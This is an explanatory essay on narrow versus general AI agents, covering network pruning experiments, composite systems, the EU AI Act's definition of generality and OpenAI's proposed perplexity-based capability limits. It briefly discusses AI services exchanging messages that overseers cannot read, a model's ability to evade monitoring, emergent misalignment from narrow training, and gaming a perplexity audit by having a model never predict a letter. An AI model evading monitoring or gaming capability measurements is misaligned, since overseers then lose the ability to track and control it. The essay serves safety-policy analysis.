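Pruning a network down to one skill is difficult when skills share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of the odd-or-even puzzle, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family. Accuracy on the family they wanted to keep fell quickly, though a little more training restored it. They could often also restore some skill at the other family, which the pruning was supposed to remove. How much the two skills overlapped depended heavily on the network's random starting values.

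A different procedure worked much better on these small networks. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues continued training on the wanted family and added a penalty for every neuron with sizeable connections. The easiest way to reduce this penalty is to shut down whole neurons that are no longer needed. Afterwards, the researchers could delete more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and they could not restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

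They then turned to more natural tasks, such as recognising handwritten even digits. They started from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons and required each small replacement to be at least 97% accurate. Pruned networks reached that standard with fewer neurons and less training data than networks trained from scratch or by distillation. The other methods couldn't reach it consistently with fewer than 25 neurons.

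The results were similar for a language model with about a billion parameters, cut down to a specialist in predicting Python code. For a given model size and amount of new data, pruning followed by more training beat both distillation and training from scratch by a wide margin. But after some further training, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. The model does not seem to store its knowledge of Python separately from its other knowledge.

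These results are more encouraging about efficiency than about safety. Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit and Python specialists outside their specialities, so nobody knows how much of the general model's other ability, such as its knowledge of chemistry, survived. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training the original model, because it assumes that a developer already has one. That assumption is reasonable for a company that wants a cheaper product. It is less useful if the aim is to avoid creating a dangerous general system, since that system has to exist before anyone can prune it.

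Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for building narrow agents depend on how general models work. If a general model is a large collection of mechanisms for particular tasks, a developer should be able to move the relevant ones into a small model. If its ability comes from a single method that works on everything, a specialist as good as the general model would need that method too, and might then not be narrow in any useful sense.

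### Dangerous specialists and combined systems

A system can be narrow by any test and still do great harm in its own field, for example if it only designs toxic molecules. Aguirre accepts this, and compares a tool to a chainsaw and a general autonomous system to a pet tiger. He notes that someone who wants a chemical weapon today would have to find and persuade a team of chemists to help, and that a capable, obedient tool would remove that obstacle. He therefore supports strict limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify, because users can usually remove the safeguards.

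Narrowness helps overseers locate this danger, but doesn't reduce it. They know in advance that the molecule designer could be misused to design poisons, so they can restrict access to it. With a general agent, they would have to think of every field in which it might be dangerous.

Combining specialists raises a different difficulty, because testing the parts separately may miss failures that appear only in combination. Drexler's services are meant to work together, and Aguirre recommends composite systems in which only the whole is both general and highly capable. Testing each of 20 services 300 times takes 6,000 runs. But work can pass through three different services in 6,840 possible orders, and testing each of those chains 300 times would take about 2.1 million runs, as many as the broad robot needed in the previous section.

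In practice most of those chains would never occur. A composite also has one advantage over a single network, because its services have to pass messages to one another and overseers can read, limit or cut off those messages. Aguirre's case for composites depends on people being able to monitor and understand how the components interact. This advantage would shrink if the services exchanged thousands of messages a second, or used something more efficient than readable text.

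A person or a program also has to decide which service does what, because a request to get the house ready for guests doesn't mention cups, windows or dishwashers. Having a person break the request into tasks keeps the system under close control but saves less work. Software that does this must handle every kind of request the household makes, so its range of goals is as broad as the robot's. A planning service could hand over its plan and stop, which would fit Drexler's model, but it would not be narrow. Limiting its autonomy would then matter much more than limiting its goals.

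### Demand for general systems

One general model can serve many applications, which is convenient for developers and customers. If training in more environments also improves the agent at work it already does, narrowing the training may make the product worse even at its intended job. A cautious developer may also lose customers to one who builds the general system.

Aguirre replies that people could get most of what they want from less general tools. He thinks medical researchers need powerful instruments more than they need a million artificial colleagues. He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback, but he argues for accepting the delay because it preserves the choice. If general superhuman systems turn out to have great benefits, he says, almost everyone can still enjoy them later, whereas a catastrophe can't be undone.

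The word "almost" covers the people who would die of diseases that a faster route might have cured, so the argument needs an estimate of how long the wait would be and how likely the catastrophe is. It also works only if most developers wait. If one company stops building general systems, it gives up what it would have gained from them but removes little of the risk unless others follow.

### Narrow training on a broad model

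Training an existing language model on a narrow set of goals is not enough to make a narrow agent. It narrows the goals only in the last stage of training, and most of the agent's abilities come from earlier stages. SIMA 2, for instance, kept most of its coding ability after training on games. Similarly, an agent fine-tuned to book flights can probably still write a phishing email.

Narrow training can also have broad effects, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. A small network trained only on code would probably avoid these effects, because it would have learned no other bad behaviour to associate with cheating.

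"Narrow agent" can mean at least three things: a model trained only on a narrow task, a model that lost its other skills through pruning or unlearning, or a general model that a developer has instructed to do one job. The last is by far the easiest to make, but also the least likely to stay narrow when someone gives it different instructions.

### Generality in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different applications. The definition is based on what the model can do, regardless of how many goals it was trained on. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market.

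Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

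Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission relies partly on computation. Its 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. This is only a guide, and a model that only transcribes speech would not count, however much computation was used to train it.

The Act allows generality but gives developers a modest reason to avoid it, and that reason is weaker for companies that adapt existing models. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model normally takes on the duties for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so responsibility mostly stays with the original developer. This makes sense if a broad model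 stays broad after narrow fine-tuning.

The rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so a sufficiently narrow system for designing toxins could fall outside them, even if it were more dangerous than many chatbots. Other laws may still apply to it.

### A limit on general capability

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, whatever its range of goals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. The proposal leaves open where the first limit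 should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer who broke the rules.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For N tokens of text, its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token)

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower is better. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI takes its measurements on its own internal code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99.

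OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most methods used to build AI draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

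Perplexity per token is easy to compute but harder to compare across models. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. If one splits the word into two tokens, each with probability 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the other splits it into four tokens, each with probability 1/2, its perplexity is 2, though it predicts the word no better. Measuring perplexity per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference.

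A developer could also make a model's perplexity score worse on purpose. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

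The choice of text used for the measurement also matters. On code alone, a specialist like the pruned Python model might score better than a more general model that is weaker at programming, so a limit measured only on code could block a narrow system and allow a broad one.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and added Anthropic's own, but pointed out that pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity) does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

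| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had both a lower loss and a lower capability score than o3, so a limit based on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

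Kaplan also worries that if developers can't improve pretraining, they will have more reason to seek gains from reinforcement learning, perhaps by using smaller pretrained models and training them much more heavily afterwards. Developers assign goals and graders during this later stage. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that it has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and that faulty ones seem to have contributed to some recent incidents. If a limit led developers to add environments without checking them better, the number of faulty ones would grow in proportion.

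This is a prediction about how companies would respond, and the table doesn't test it. Developers were already expanding reinforcement learning without any limit on pretraining, so the question is how much a limit would speed that up. Larsen and colleagues are unsure how far such training can go without better pretrained models, but think it plausible that existing ones are already good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that developers would keep finding better pretraining methods during the pause, so that capabilities could jump when the limit was lifted or broken. They still favour the proposal because it would provide some extra time and create a standard to which developers could add other limits.

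Kaplan suggests tracking three more things: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the figures. Gains from reinforcement learning would then count towards a limit wherever they came from. But a capability score wouldn't show how a model was trained. A model that practised in 100 carefully checked environments could score the same as one that practised in 10,000 faulty ones.
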